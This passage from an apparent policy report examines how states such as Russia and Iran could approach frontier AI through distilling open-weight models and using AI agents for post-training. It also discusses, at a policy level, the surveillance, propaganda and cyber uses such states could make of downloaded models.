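| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but little of it on GPQA. Its 33.8% on GPQA reflects very little knowledge, since random guessing among the four options gives 25%. A small model can apparently learn a problem-solving method from examples, but it has less room for facts about chemistry or physics. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, far more than the active count in the table, so the students' scores are more impressive for their size than they look there.

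This kind of training takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H800 chips could do in three days at 40% of their theoretical speed. Generating the answers with R1 takes another 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Alibaba had already used about 3,000 times as much compute as these two steps combined to pre-train the student, so distillation saves a state very little compute if it trains the base model itself.

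It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves overall. On MATH, the distilled Qwen models matched models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, but on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on distillation's saving because the recipe included other improvements. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though casual votes are a poor measure of performance on difficult work. If distillation cut the required compute to a quarter, it would shorten the wait in the catch-up formula by about 1.3 years, assuming a threefold yearly fall and a flat budget. This gain is additional because the threefold rate excludes distillation.

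### The dispute over distillation

American companies object when rivals collect answers from their closed models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of those outputs, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

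Outsiders can't settle this argument, because a model's scores don't show where its training text came from. The outcome affects Russia and Iran mostly indirectly. A Russian or Iranian team has no official access to Claude or ChatGPT, but it can still distil DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own servers, where nobody can detect it or close an account. If American companies protected their outputs, new Chinese models might improve more slowly, and so would any models distilled from them.

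A distilled model also lags because the model it learns from was already behind. If a state distils a Chinese model that was released six months after its American equivalent, it starts six months behind and then needs time to train its own model. Leading companies can lengthen the delay by keeping their strongest models to themselves or selling them only to chosen customers.

Developers also cannot copy everything a strong model does through distillation. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which needs practice environments, graders and machines that can run thousands of attempts at once. Training on a teacher model's good answers gives the student model examples of success but little practice at recovering from its own errors. The developer also has to choose which questions to put to the teacher. Distilled models tend to do well on the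 tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, so a team that chooses questions badly can produce a model that scores well on those tests but works poorly in use.

### Agents that train models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do the engineering too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training by themselves. Post-training is the most relevant skill for a state that starts from an open-weight model. The paper also cites tests of related skills, such as replicating published AI research and reproducing improvements that sped up a small model's training.

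*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) ran *PostTrainBench* with four small models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. An agent had ten hours and a single Nvidia H20 chip to improve the scores of one of these models. It had to find or write training data, run the training, test the results and decide what to change. The paper also introduced tools that divide the work into planning, data preparation, training, testing and record-keeping, so that the agent doesn't lose track over many hours.

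| Model acting as the agent | Average score, command line only | Average score with AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1 | 19.6 |

The tools helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weaker agent, more than GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about half as much as GPT-5.4 without the tools and nearly three-quarters as much with them. An organised working method, which experienced engineers can write down and share, apparently made up for part of what the model lacked. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the tools still scored lower than GPT-5.4 without them.

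Agents seem better at carrying out a plan than at choosing one. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines 1,338 attempts by agents to train models, with an average of 3.8 training runs and 13.8 tests per attempt. The agents completed the whole process reliably and improved on the starting models on all seven benchmarks. In one attempt, Anthropic's Claude Code trained four versions of a model within four hours and raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 10% to 65%. It then kept adjusting the learning rate, choosing new samples of data and training for longer. The paper concludes that execution is not the main limit and that improving it would bring little further gain. The Claude Code example suggests that the limit is judgement about what to try, which an inexperienced team also lacks.

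The experiments are very small compared with a national program. An H20 running for ten hours at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the compute used to pre-train the largest K2-Horizon model. At this scale, agents can make many mistakes without wasting much compute, and a single chip never has to wait for a thousand others. The results show little about the problems that took Meta and the K2 Team so much work, such as faults that appear only on large clusters or a loss spike after months of training.

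Russia and Iran also have a narrower choice of agents. A state program that used Claude or GPT through a reseller or a false account could suddenly lose access, and it would let an American company see its training code. The program could instead run DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its own chips, so that model's score in these experiments is the better guide to what a sanctioned state can expect. Russia also has GigaChat 4, which Sber reports can work for several hours without supervision. Newer models, both open-weight and closed, probably score higher than those in the table.

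### Weak teams and strong teams

No experiment has yet compared an inexperienced team with an expert one using the same agents. The inexperienced team would probably gain more on routine work, because agents can already write data pipelines, find bugs in training code and restart crashed runs, which a new team would otherwise spend months learning to do. If agents halved the compute such a team wastes, its wait would shorten by about seven and a half months, assuming that the compute required falls threefold each year and the budget stays flat.

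Experts are better than newcomers at noticing when an agent is wrong. Hugging Face's engineers caught the fault in SmolLM3 because its scores were worse than they expected. A newcomer might have accepted those scores, especially if an agent was reporting steady progress. Experts can also give agents the routine work and spend their own time on decisions that agents make badly.

Companies with the most chips have a further advantage because they can run more copies of better agents. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the resulting gains as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected this to change within a few years. It warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. Agents could therefore help Iran match a 2026 model sooner while leaving it further behind the newest models.

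### Harmful uses that need only a downloaded model

A state can do many of the things that worry other governments without training its own model. A security service can use an open-weight model to sort intercepted messages, write propaganda in fluent Persian or draft phishing emails. The Atlantic Council warns that an authoritarian buyer of Russian AI could use it to suppress opposition content, label protests as security threats or flag citizens who ask sensitive questions. Such work depends more on volume than on exceptional ability. Once a good enough model is public, a state can start within weeks, so a forecast based on when it could train an equivalent model would put the start date much too late.

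Military drones also don't need frontier training, because recognising a vehicle from the air takes a small model, suitable footage and a chip light enough to fly. CSIS finds that Western suppliers still provide much of the technology behind Russia's autonomous drones and that China supplies less than 9% of the AI-related components. Controls on those components probably limit Russia's drones more than a shortage of people who can pre-train a language model does.

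Hackers can write convincing emails and adapt known attack programs with a downloaded model, but finding unknown flaws in well-defended software takes a much more capable one. AsiaOne reports that models such as Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. A state that wants to find such flaws before its targets fix them would have to train a model close to the frontier. Open models, distillation and AI agents cannot take it there, because open-weight teacher models are already months behind and the best agents belong to the companies the state would be trying to match.

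A state that can wait may get the ability without training its own model. If scaling01's trend line holds, a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. If the Chinese developer publishes the weights, Russian and Iranian hackers can use them the same week, although defenders will have had comparable tools for 11 months. China's draft rules could either block or permit publication. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, and a general model that programs well enough can do both. But the rules also promise near-automatic licences for open releases.
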